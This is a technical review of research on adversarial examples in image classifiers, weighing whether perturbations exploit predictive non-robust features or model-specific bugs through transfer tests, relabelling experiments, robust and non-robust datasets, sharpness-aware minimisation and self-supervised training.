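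A student trained on perturbed noise learned something about digits and clothes but nothing about CIFAR-10 photographs. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise is too different from natural images for the student to learn features that work on both. For CIFAR-10, then, the student learns from perturbations alone only in the sense that they supply the correct labels. It still seems to need photographs to learn from the perturbations.

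### A theorem for any data distribution

The later theorems by Kumano assume a very wide network instead of orthogonality. They apply to any data distribution, perturbation budget and training time, and to an ordinary attack that takes one step along the gradient.

The proof uses the fact that each weight in a very wide network hardly changes during training, an effect known as lazy training. Almost all the hidden units that respond to a given image at the start still respond to it at the end, which makes the network's behaviour easy to calculate. For the simplest loss, the perturbation of image $x_n$ points along

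$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\kappa(x_n, x_k)\,x_k + \xi_n$$

where T is the teacher's training time. For standard hidden units, κ is the probability that a randomly chosen unit responds to both images, so images similar to $x_n$ count more. The remainder ξ comes from the network's random starting weights. The sum can grow with the training time and the number of pixels, while the remainder stays roughly the same size, so longer training and larger images make the perturbation match the training data more closely.

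Kumano proves that, with random targets, the student and teacher very probably agree on an image z if simplified versions of the two models classify z the same way and z is far enough from the boundary of each simplified version.

This last condition assumes much of what one would like to prove. The theorem covers any distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that most images from it will meet the conditions. Kumano does show that the simplified versions must agree when z consistently correlates positively with one class and negatively with the other. They may disagree if z correlates positively with half of the label-weighted training images and negatively with the other half.

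The required width is also impractical, since it grows with the square of the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that square is about 9.4 million, before accounting for training time. But much smaller networks showed the effect in practice. About 100 hidden units were enough for artificial data with 100 values per input, where the square is 10,000.

The analysis covers only two-layer networks, whose perturbations are mixtures of the training images. Kumano acknowledges that deep networks also learn higher-level features, which the theorem can't describe.

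### When the copied classifier is useful

These results suggest that perturbations carry whatever the teacher learned, and that a student can recover much of it. What the student recovers can help it classify new images if the teacher learned to recognise classes such as cats, but not if the teacher only memorised random labels.

Wallace is therefore right that distillation explains how the student learns, but it doesn't explain why the student does well on photographs that neither network has seen. The student can do that only if at least some of the patterns in the perturbations predict the classes of new images, as Ilyas and colleagues claim. A teacher could classify images using useful patterns but be vulnerable only through useless ones, and a student would then learn very little from its perturbations.

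The theorems don't show that these patterns are non-robust. Kumano and colleagues say they leave that question aside, and using random targets can't settle it, because random targets pass on robust features too. They analyse reversed labels in an appendix, but they assume that the teacher relies only on non-robust features. The evidence for non-robust features still comes from the shifted-target experiments.

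To separate memorised patterns from useful ones, one could train a teacher on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels replaced at random, then train a student on the teacher's perturbations. If the student reproduced those wrong labels and also classified new images correctly, the perturbations would contain both kinds of pattern.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that natural images lie close to a thin surface in the space of possible images. During training, the network's decision boundary first moves close to this surface, then forms shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side of the boundary. The quickest way to cross the boundary is therefore to leave the surface almost at a right angle. In the paper's examples, the part of a perturbation pointing off the surface was almost enough to change the label by itself, while the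 part along the surface had hardly any effect. This geometric account raises the question of where the useful patterns in perturbations are.

The paper links the off-surface directions to non-robust features and calls the two accounts complementary. But clean images barely vary in off-surface directions, so a student could learn very little about them from a pattern there. The student may instead learn from the part of the perturbation that lies along the surface. That part is small, but it resembles the target class, and the linear derivation shows how tiny, consistent changes can add up over 50,000 images. The estimated surface may also be too smooth. The researchers built it with a network that compresses images heavily, which could discard fine patterns that vary between real photographs and help predict their classes.

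## Telling features from bugs by transfer

The relabelling experiments show that perturbations can contain patterns that predict the labels of new images, but they don't show how often ordinary attacks depend on such patterns. Researchers have mostly tried to find this out by testing whether perturbations transfer between models.

### Why transfer counts as evidence

Networks trained separately on similar data should share fragile patterns but not accidental flaws, so transfer should indicate that a perturbation alters a feature. Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by training five network architectures on the shifted-target dataset, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. They also measured how often perturbations made against the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each architecture. The architectures that classified clean images most accurately after training on the dataset were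 also the ones whose ordinary networks were fooled most often. The features account predicts this, although five architectures are a small sample.

More direct evidence comes from a perturbation made without a source model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) shifted MNIST images of 3s and 7s along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. A shift with an ℓ2 length of 4 lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The shift is a pattern in the data that predicts the label, and no model's flaws could have influenced it. It isn't entirely invisible, because it left a faint "ghost" digit in some images.

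### An attack designed not to transfer

If perturbations transfer because they alter shared features, an attack that avoids shared features shouldn't transfer. Nakkiran built one. Ordinary PGD looks for an image x that lowers the attacked network's loss for the target class t. Nakkiran's version instead lowers

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where f is the attacked network, y is the correct class and the $f_i$ are ten other ResNet-18s trained from different random starting weights. The attack therefore pushes f toward the target while keeping the other ten networks on the correct answer.

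Suppose the attacker wants a network to label a dog "aeroplane". Aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so ordinary PGD may make the picture slightly bluer. The other ten networks also associate blue with aeroplanes, so the added term penalises this change and favours changes that affect only f.

Nakkiran tested both attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows how often each attack made the attacked network predict the target label, and how often it did the same to a new ResNet-18 that was not among the ten. The last two columns are for students trained on shifted-target datasets made with each attack.

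| Budget | Attack | Attacked network | New network | Student: correct class | Student: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Non-transferring | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| ℓ2, 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| ℓ2, 2.5 | Non-transferring | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The students trained on non-transferring perturbations learned mainly from the visible content of the images, so they usually labelled a clean image as the next class.

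The 2.5% accuracy is not quite conclusive. The added term rewards any change that makes the other ten networks more confident in the correct class, so the attack may add fragile patterns of that class to the image. These patterns have the wrong label in a shifted-target dataset and would lower the student's accuracy, even if some patterns of the target class were also present.

Random targets avoid this problem because patterns of the original class then don't help predict the training label. With random targets, Crawford and colleagues got 11.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD. By Fano's inequality, the minimum information in the student's predictions falls from 1.16 bits to about 0.001 bits. Random targets also let faint traces of robust features raise accuracy, so a result this close to chance is strong evidence that the perturbations contained almost no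 usable pattern of the target class.

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to ImageNet and to networks with different architectures, with a larger budget of 32/255. The attack on a ResNet-50 still succeeded on 99.6% of ImageNet images, while the share that also fooled a VGG-16, whose gradients the attack had used, fell from 50.3% to 0.6%. When the attack instead used a retrained copy of the network it was meant to avoid fooling, 3% to 11% of perturbations still fooled the real network on CIFAR-10, and 21% to 31% did on ImageNet. These rates count any wrong answer, whereas Nakkiran counted only the target class, so the results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that on larger images, a perturbation designed to avoid fooling a few known networks may still fool others.

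Wang, Zhang and colleagues also showed that a perturbation contains information about whether it will transfer to other networks. They trained classifiers to predict, from the perturbation alone, whether it would fool both of two other networks, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four outcomes were equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Classifiers trained separately for each image class were right at least 90.6% of the time, which corresponds to at least 1.4 of a possible 2 bits.

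### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's black-and-white images, described earlier, show how a bug can arise when the data contain no useful fragile pattern. Two white images differ by at most 0.2 in any pixel, while a white image and a black one differ by at least 1.8 in every pixel, so a classifier could separate the two classes by a wide margin.

But the network learned to reproduce 99.9% of its training labels, including the wrong ones. It therefore had to give opposite answers to white images that differed only in their noise. This forced it to draw boundaries between images less than 0.2 apart, so a tiny change could flip its answers. Both kinds of noise are necessary, because the wrong labels create the exceptions to memorise and the pixel noise lets the network tell them from the other images.

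Nakkiran presents this as a bug, but it also fits the irrelevant-bits account, since the network errs by using pixel noise unrelated to colour. It might not fit the usual idea of a bug as specific to one model. Two networks trained on the same 10,000 images would memorise the same exceptions, so some perturbations might transfer between them. Nakkiran gives no transfer results for this example.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that the squares neatly demonstrate an earlier theoretical prediction that a model can become vulnerable by overfitting a limited sample. In their view, fixing such bugs won't solve the problem, because models will still rely on non-robust features. They also added the non-transferring dataset to their plot of the five architectures, where its low transfer and low student accuracy put it on the same trendline.

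Another part of their reply is less convincing. They argue that if PGD added only a slight trace of non-robust features, a student trained on shifted targets would still rely mainly on visible content, and their own student didn't. But in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ test of ordinary PGD, the student did, choosing the next class more often than the correct one (40.4% against 23.7%). Whether the perturbation or the visible content has more influence therefore depends on the attack and the training.

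Both sides accept that some adversarial examples exploit features and others are bugs. Nakkiran even concludes that standard PGD finds features. The remaining question is how often PGD finds bugs instead.

### A score for each perturbation

Crawford and colleagues developed a score to estimate this. For each network they attack, they train four more that differ only in their random seeds, and average the four networks' predicted probabilities. If the average hardly changes when they add the perturbation, they treat the perturbation as a bug of the attacked network. If it changes as much as it would between two clean images from different classes, they conclude that the attack has altered features of the data.

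They measure the change with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If p and q are the ensemble's probabilities before and after the attack and m is their average, the distance is

$$JS(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

This distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and 1 if they have no class in common. A confident ensemble gives larger distances than a less confident one, so Crawford and colleagues divide the result by the average distance between clean images of the original class and clean images of the target class. A score near 0 indicates a bug, and a score of 1 means that the two sets of probabilities differ as much as those for, say, clean images of a cat and a dog do on average.

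An example with two classes shows how the score behaves. Suppose the ensemble gives 98% probability to the correct class of any clean image.

| Probability of the original class after the attack | Score |
|---|---|
| 98% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.55 |
| 2% | 1 |

The highest cutoff Crawford and colleagues use for bugs, 0.10, is strict. In this example, a perturbation would exceed it once the ensemble's confidence fell below about 94%, even if all four networks still gave the right answer.

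They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of targeted PGD and scored only the attacks that changed the network's prediction. The last column below is the share of low scores multiplied by the share of images that the network misclassified under attack. It is an upper limit because the network already misclassified some of those images before the attack.

| Training | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | Share of all images, at most |
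|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 22% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 38% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 14% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% | 9% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% | 14% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% | 21% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 3% |

For the standard network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget were bugs, but that share fell steadily as the budget grew. Crawford and colleagues conclude that creating a bug often takes a smaller perturbation than altering a feature. Bugs still rose as a share of all images between budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, because many more attacks succeeded at the larger budget.

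The adversarially trained network followed the same pattern at larger budgets, with bugs becoming rare only at 32/255. It resisted both small bugs and small changes to features, so adversarial training seems to protect against both.

### Easy to make, but rare in ordinary attacks

At a budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's attack fooled the target network on 98.6% of images, and the perturbations hardly ever transferred to other networks. Nearly every image therefore has a bug within this budget. Yet when Crawford and colleagues used ordinary PGD with the same budget, only 0.2% of successful perturbations scored low enough to count as bugs.

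Crawford and colleagues suggest that this is because predictive patterns shape the loss throughout training, so the gradient tends to point toward them even when a bug is available.

Another reason is probably that PGD doesn't stop when the label changes. If a bug fools the network with a change of 1/255, PGD with a budget of 8/255 still uses its remaining steps to make the network more confident in the target, and those steps can alter features that other networks use. The score then describes the final perturbation, not the smallest change that would have fooled the network. A low share of bugs at 8/255 therefore doesn't mean that a network would be safe if it stopped using non-robust features.

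Nakkiran's test also used a strict cutoff, counting a perturbation as transferring only if it gave a new network the target label. At 8/255, 47.9% of PGD perturbations failed to do so. Most perturbations at this budget probably have some effect on other networks, but many don't change the prediction to the target class.

### Testing perturbations with crops and colour changes

Crawford and colleagues also tested their expectation that perturbations of data features survive the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training. They made targeted perturbations with a budget of 16/255, using both PGD and Nakkiran's method, and then applied these changes.

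| Attack | Target label before | Target label after | Correct label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.0% | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Non-transferring | 98.1% | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The large difference supports the distinction between features and bugs, but the attacked network's confidence could explain part of it. PGD can use its whole budget to push that network toward the target class, while the non-transferring attack must also avoid fooling the other networks. Its images may therefore end up closer to the decision boundary, where any disturbance could undo the attack. Comparing perturbed images that the attacked network classifies with equal confidence would control for this.

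The added term may also explain why so many of the non-transferring images went back to the correct class, since the attack had been making the other networks more confident in that class.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around adversarial images and found that bugs sit in narrow dips, where a small random change makes the target label much less likely. Perturbations with high scores sit in wider dips, similar to those around clean images. This led them to examine a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours networks whose loss stays low when their weights change slightly:

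$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon; x, y)\right]$$

Adversarial training trains a network against the most damaging changes to its input images. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) leaves the images as they are and trains against the most damaging change to the network's weights, up to a set size. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) found that SAM also made networks harder to attack. In one comparison with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, SAM raised accuracy under attack from 3.4% to 25.4% and clean accuracy from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget reached 57.5% under attack, but only 64.2% on clean images.

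They attribute this to robust features. A layer computes Wx from its input x, and a change to either W or x changes the result, so a network that tolerates one kind of change may tolerate the other. They also analysed the example from Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones, and compared the weight on the strong feature with the total weight on the weak ones. Adversarial training multiplies this ratio by η/(η − ε), where η is the strength of a weak feature and ε is the budget. SAM multiplies it by about

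$$1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2$$

where ε is now the size of the change to the weights. Adversarial training with a budget of half η would double the ratio, but SAM with a weight change of 0.1 would raise it by only 0.7%. The theorem shows that SAM shifts weight in the right direction, but the shift looks too small to explain the improvement in their experiments.

Crawford and colleagues argue that SAM mainly removes bugs. With SAM, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8% at a budget of 1/255, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. Multiplying these shares by how often each attack succeeded gives the following approximate percentages of all images:

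| Budget | Score | Standard training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Below 0.10 | 22% | 6% |
| 1/255 | 0.10 or higher | 12% | 15% |
| 3/255 | Below 0.10 | 38% | 15% |
| 3/255 | 0.10 or higher | 58% | 78% |

The improvement comes entirely from fewer low-scoring attacks. High-scoring attacks became slightly more common, and at 3/255 this increase offset most of the reduction in bugs.

Crawford and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation has to be to alter data features enough to fool each network. They followed the ensemble's gradient rather than each network's own, so that the attack would use patterns the networks shared. The average ℓ∞ size was 0.013 (about 3.3 on the 0–255 scale) for both standard training and SAM, and 0.051, about four times as large, for adversarial training. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that SAM teaches more robust features.

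The scores may have changed for another reason, because the four comparison networks were also trained with SAM. If SAM makes networks more similar to one another, perturbations would transfer better between them and so score higher. The measurements of perturbation size are therefore better evidence.

### Features that other models ignore

Transfer can miss a feature that only one model has learned. Tramèr and colleagues constructed such a case with MNIST 3s and 7s. They changed two centre pixels to have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, so the sign of their product predicts the label perfectly. A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model can't, because it only adds up weighted pixels.

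Before this change, more than 60% of perturbations transferred between the two models. Afterwards, an attack on the quadratic model could reverse the product without affecting the linear model, and the linear model's perturbations no longer fooled the quadratic one. The product is a useful feature, so a transfer test between these models would wrongly classify the attack as a bug. Crawford and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing networks with the same architecture, but two such networks can still learn different features.

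In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested this with pairs of networks. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image so that the two networks would give it different random labels. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, this worked on more than 90% of images. They then trained new networks on the perturbed images, some with the labels chosen for the first network and others with the labels chosen for the second.

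Two attacked ResNet-18s with the same starting weights labeled the same perturbed images differently. New ResNet-18s trained on these images scored 50.1% on clean images when trained with one network's labels and 59.2% with the other's. The perturbed images therefore contained learnable patterns of two different classes, and each attacked network responded to a different one. When a perturbation makes one network predict the target class but not another, the second network may be responding to other features in the same image.

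The targets were random, so some of this accuracy probably comes from leaked robust features. But the new networks would have learned nothing useful from the perturbations if they consisted only of flaws specific to one model.

The relabelling test can also miss features. In another experiment, Waseda and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 together and labelled the images with the VGG-16's targets. A new VGG-16 trained on these images scored 71.0%, but a new ResNet-18 scored 10.2%, which is no better than chance. Unless that training run failed, the images contained patterns that the VGG-16 could learn but the ResNet-18 couldn't. A negative result is therefore more convincing if several architectures fail to learn.

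### Flaws that models share

Perturbations can also transfer because networks share a flaw. The four comparison networks in Crawford and colleagues' test learned from the same images as the network under attack, so they could all have picked up the same chance correlations or memorised the same wrong labels. Perturbations that exploit these flaws would transfer among the networks, even though the flaws don't help predict anything about new images. Training the comparison networks on separate images would remove this problem. Szegedy and colleagues did something similar on MNIST and found that many perturbations still transferred, so shared training images can't be the only cause of transfer.

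Models may also share flaws because they learn in the same way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports that perturbations hardly transfer between networks trained with different kinds of objectives.

Some transfer may occur because the boundaries of different models are close together. Tramèr and colleagues measured these distances on MNIST and found that boundaries were usually close together in every direction they tried, including random ones. In the direction of an attack, the source network's boundary was 1.64 away from a typical image, and another network's boundary was only 0.32 away from the source network's. Their perturbations had a length of 5, far more than needed to cross both boundaries. Shared features could explain why the boundaries are so close, but the measurements don't show this.

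Large perturbations also damage images in general. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that an untargeted attack with the common budget of 16/255 can lower the accuracy of many models even if they share no particular weakness. They recommend using a budget of 4/255, or requiring the other model to give the attacker's target label. Nakkiran's 52.1% for ordinary PGD is good evidence of a shared weakness by the stricter target-label standard.

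When a perturbation transfers because models share features, those features may still be robust. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations made against adversarially trained networks transfer especially well. The paper attributes this to these networks relying on whole objects, while ordinary networks may rely on details such as feather textures or patches of background. Transfer is therefore evidence that a perturbation alters a pattern several models use, but a separate test is needed to show whether that pattern is fragile and whether it predicts labels.

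### Transfer to hand-designed features

The test is more informative when the comparison model shares as little as possible with a neural network. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, used classifiers based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a set of hand-designed image features. HOG converts an image to grey, divides it into small cells and counts the edges in each cell that run in each of a few directions. An accident of neural-network training is unlikely to affect these counts and the network in the same way.

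Hsain and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images to fool a VGG-16, then tested the images on four standard classifiers that used HOG features. FGSM with a budget of 4/255 caused relative accuracy drops of 16.6% to 59.1%, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification systems.

However, they tested the classifiers on the training images. Some classifiers had largely memorised those images, and a perturbation can make a memorised image look new. The table uses their basic HOG settings and adds accuracy on new, clean images, which they estimated by holding back part of the data.

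| Classifier | Training images, clean | Training images, FGSM | Training images, PGD | New images, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% | 26.9% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% | 41.3% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% | 33.4% |

The kernel support vector machine's accuracy on training images seems to drop the most, from 74.3% to 31.0% under FGSM. Most of that drop could come from losing the benefit of memorisation, since the classifier was right on only 33.4% of new images without any attack. Under PGD, three of the four classifiers were at least as accurate on perturbed training images as on new clean ones.

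The linear support vector machine is the exception. It had memorised very little, since it was almost equally accurate on training images and new ones, yet FGSM lowered its accuracy from 42.0% to 27.4%. The drop needs another explanation, possibly shared features.

Ordinary distortion is another possible explanation. A patch of clear sky has almost no edges, so even a faint pattern of pixel changes can determine which edges HOG finds there. Random changes of the same size might do similar damage, but Hsain and colleagues did not test them. Distortion would also fit the finding that FGSM did more damage than PGD in every combination of classifier and settings, because FGSM changes every pixel by the full amount, while PGD may change many of them by less. Hsain and colleagues suggest instead that PGD did less damage because it adapts too closely to the VGG-16.

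The perturbations may also have been larger than intended. Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of about 0.83 between original and perturbed images at a budget of 8/255. Changes that small should normally leave the similarity above 0.99, so either the perturbations exceeded the budget or the comparison used altered versions of the images.

A targeted attack on new images, with random noise as a control, would be a much better test. If perturbations aimed at "truck" made the linear classifier label more images "truck" than random noise did, memorisation or general damage to the images could not easily explain its mistakes.

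## Robust and non-robust datasets under other kinds of training

Most transfer tests compare networks trained on labelled images, so they can't show whether models trained in other ways use the same fragile patterns. One way to test this is to build a dataset in which only certain features predict the labels, then train several kinds of model on it. Ilyas and colleagues built two such datasets alongside their relabelling experiments.

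### How the datasets are made

Each rebuilt image needs two pictures from the training set: a target x, which supplies the label, and an unrelated starting image picked at random. A trained network turns the target into a list of numbers in its last hidden layer, written g(x), and makes its final decision from those numbers alone. Ilyas and colleagues adjust the starting image by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same numbers:

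$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

On CIFAR-10, they took 1,000 steps and let the image change by any amount that kept its pixel values valid.

An adversarially trained network produces the robust dataset. Small changes to an image barely affect such a network's features, so the procedure has to make large changes, and the image ends up looking like the target. An ordinary network produces the non-robust dataset. Small changes are enough to match the target's features, so the image still looks like the starting picture and its label seems wrong.

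The aim is for every feature that the chosen network uses to stay as predictive as before, and for all other features to become useless. Picking the starting image at random should make the other features useless, but only if matching the hidden layer doesn't change them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it doesn't.

They then used standard training on each dataset and tested the new networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The last two columns show accuracy under PGD attacks with two ℓ2 budgets.

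| Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

The network trained on the robust dataset resisted many attacks, although its training included none. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is partly a property of the data. They got the same results with architectures other than the one that produced the images, so the datasets don't simply encode one network's weights.

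Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, replaced some of the ordinary images in each training batch with robust ones. Replacing a tenth of the batch greatly improved accuracy under PGD, and replacing nine tenths lowered clean accuracy by only about 4 points. The improvement also appeared in a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18, although a ResNet-50 had produced the robust images.

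However, networks trained on the robust dataset were less robust to small rotations and shifts than networks trained on ordinary images. This is compatible with the definition of a robust feature, which depends on a particular set of allowed perturbations, so a feature that remains useful under small pixel changes may not remain useful under a 30-degree rotation.

### Training without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the two datasets are useful for other kinds of training. They trained encoders, the parts of a model that turn an image into features, in four ways:

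- **Supervised learning** trains a network to predict each image's label.
- **Contrastive learning** makes two altered copies of each image, for example with different crops and colours. It trains the encoder to give the copies similar features and to give other images different ones.
- **Masked-image modelling** hides parts of an image and trains the model to fill them in.
- **Diffusion** adds random noise to an image and trains the model to predict the noise.

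Only supervised learning uses labels at this stage. Li, Wang and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's features, using the labels of the dataset that the encoder had trained on, and tested it on ordinary images. They define relative usefulness as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy after training on the rebuilt images}}{\text{accuracy after training on the original images}}$$

Dividing by the original accuracy keeps a weak training method from making every feature look useless. The overall score is the lowest of the four scores. Tiny-ImageNet, the other dataset, has 200 classes of small photographs.

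| Dataset | Masked-image | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 | 0.691 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 | 0.074 |

The paper prints 0.672 and 0.134 as the overall Tiny-ImageNet scores, but neither is the lowest value in its row.

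Non-robust features were slightly more useful than robust ones for supervised learning on CIFAR-10, but far less useful for the other kinds of training tested. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, not "real" features.

### What a low score means

The scores are not corrected for guessing. Guessing on CIFAR-10 is right 10% of the time, so a score of 0.307 could come from guessing alone only if masked-image modelling reached less than 33% on the original images. So the non-robust features were probably of some use even in the worst case. But robust features could account for much of the remaining accuracy, because random starting images allow the same leakage as random targets. Goh's ten robust linear features scored 23.5% from leakage alone, which would give a relative usefulness of 0.307 for a method that reached 77% on the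 original images.

The bigger problem is that the non-robust dataset puts methods that train without labels at a disadvantage. Suppose an image shows a truck, has the label "cat", and contains a faint pattern associated with cats. A supervised network is trained on the label from the start, so it can learn to amplify the pattern. The other methods train the encoder without the label, so nothing pushes it to represent the image as anything but a truck. The encoder may discard the pattern before the linear classifier is trained on the labels. In the robust dataset, an image labeled "cat" looks like a cat, so any encoder that represents its visible content will do well. A low score on the non-robust dataset may therefore mean that the encoder discarded the patterns, not that they fail to predict the label.

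The faintness of the patterns matters a lot for some of these methods. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes non-robust features as low-amplitude directions, and in its artificial data robust features have 30 times the amplitude of non-robust ones. Masked-image modelling typically penalises the squared error of the filled-in pixels, so leaving out one of these robust features would add 900 times as much to the error as leaving out a non-robust one.

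Diffusion training adds noise that can be much larger than the pattern. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5, eleven times that of a perturbation with a norm of 0.5. But along any single direction the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a model that had learned the pattern's direction could still detect it. A supervised network can learn that direction from the labels.

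Faintness can't be the whole explanation, because encoders trained without labels have their own fragile patterns. In an appendix, Li, Wang and colleagues extracted non-robust features from the other three kinds of model and found that these also transferred poorly. When they started from noise images and extracted patterns from a contrastive model, a new contrastive model reached 60.0% accuracy on clean images, compared with only 18.7% for a supervised network, 13.7% for a diffusion model and 10.1% for a masked-image model. So contrastive learning can pick up some faint patterns, and supervised learning misses some patterns that predict the label.

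This result also counts against the claim that non-robust features aren't real. The contrastive encoder learned without labels, yet its non-robust features helped predict the classes of new photographs, which a shortcut specific to supervised learning can't explain.

### Useful for whom?

Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature by its correlation with the label, and a pattern keeps that correlation even if models trained another way don't use it. If a supervised classifier relies on the pattern, an attacker can exploit it, regardless of what a diffusion model would learn from the same images.

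Taking the lowest score also means that any one method can pull the overall score down. Contrastive training with strong random colour changes teaches an encoder to ignore colour, so the difference between a lemon and a lime could get a low score even though it is robust and obvious to a person. Adding a fifth method could lower the overall score but never raise it. The measure is better understood as showing how widely a pattern is used across different models. This is useful to know, and experiments that use only supervised training, such as those on medical images by Mouton and colleagues, can't show it.

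A feature that is useful on average can still mislead a network on some images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet photographs. On 10.0% of the images, only the ordinary network was right, and on 4.3%, only the adversarially trained network was right. They argue that non-robust cues mislead the ordinary network on this second group. When they removed fine detail from the images in that group, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly.

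Some recovery was inevitable, because the test used only images that the network got wrong and accuracy could only rise from zero. Still, the same filter lowered accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on images that both networks had classified correctly, so the recovery doesn't reflect a general benefit of filtering. A feature can correlate with the label overall and still point to the wrong class on a given image.

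### Attacks across training methods

Li, Wang and colleagues found that perturbations transfer poorly between training methods, as we would expect if each method learns its own fragile patterns. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 to attack one network trained with labels and another trained by contrastive learning. Attacks that raised the classification loss had little effect on the contrastive loss, and vice versa.

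They then put a linear classifier on each encoder and attacked every model using the same classification loss. Perturbations transferred well among three supervised architectures, but poorly between models trained with different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

Li, Wang and colleagues take the weak transfer between training methods as further evidence of shortcuts. But weak transfer is also consistent with the features account, which predicts transfer only between models that learn similar features. Flaws that supervised networks share would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show whether adversarial perturbations exploit features or bugs.

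Part of the effect also comes from how Li, Wang and colleagues computed the contrastive attacks. The full contrastive loss includes random changes to the image and extra layers that the classifier doesn't use. Attacking a contrastive encoder through this loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack that pushed the image's features away from their original values lowered it to 33.2%. Li, Wang and colleagues accept that the separation between training methods is not absolute.

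### The robust dataset under stronger attacks

The robust dataset was supposed to show that changing the data alone can make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and accuracy at a budget of 0.25 levelled off at 48.3%. But all these attacks follow the gradient, and a network can resist them just because its gradient is uninformative, which is called gradient masking. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, is designed to expose gradient masking, partly by including an attack that doesn't use the gradient.

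In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) trained four networks on a robust version of CIFAR-10 and attacked them with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 59.2% | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| AlexNet | 51.6% | 25.6% | 0.0% |
| VGG-11 | 61.6% | 34.6% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 66.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

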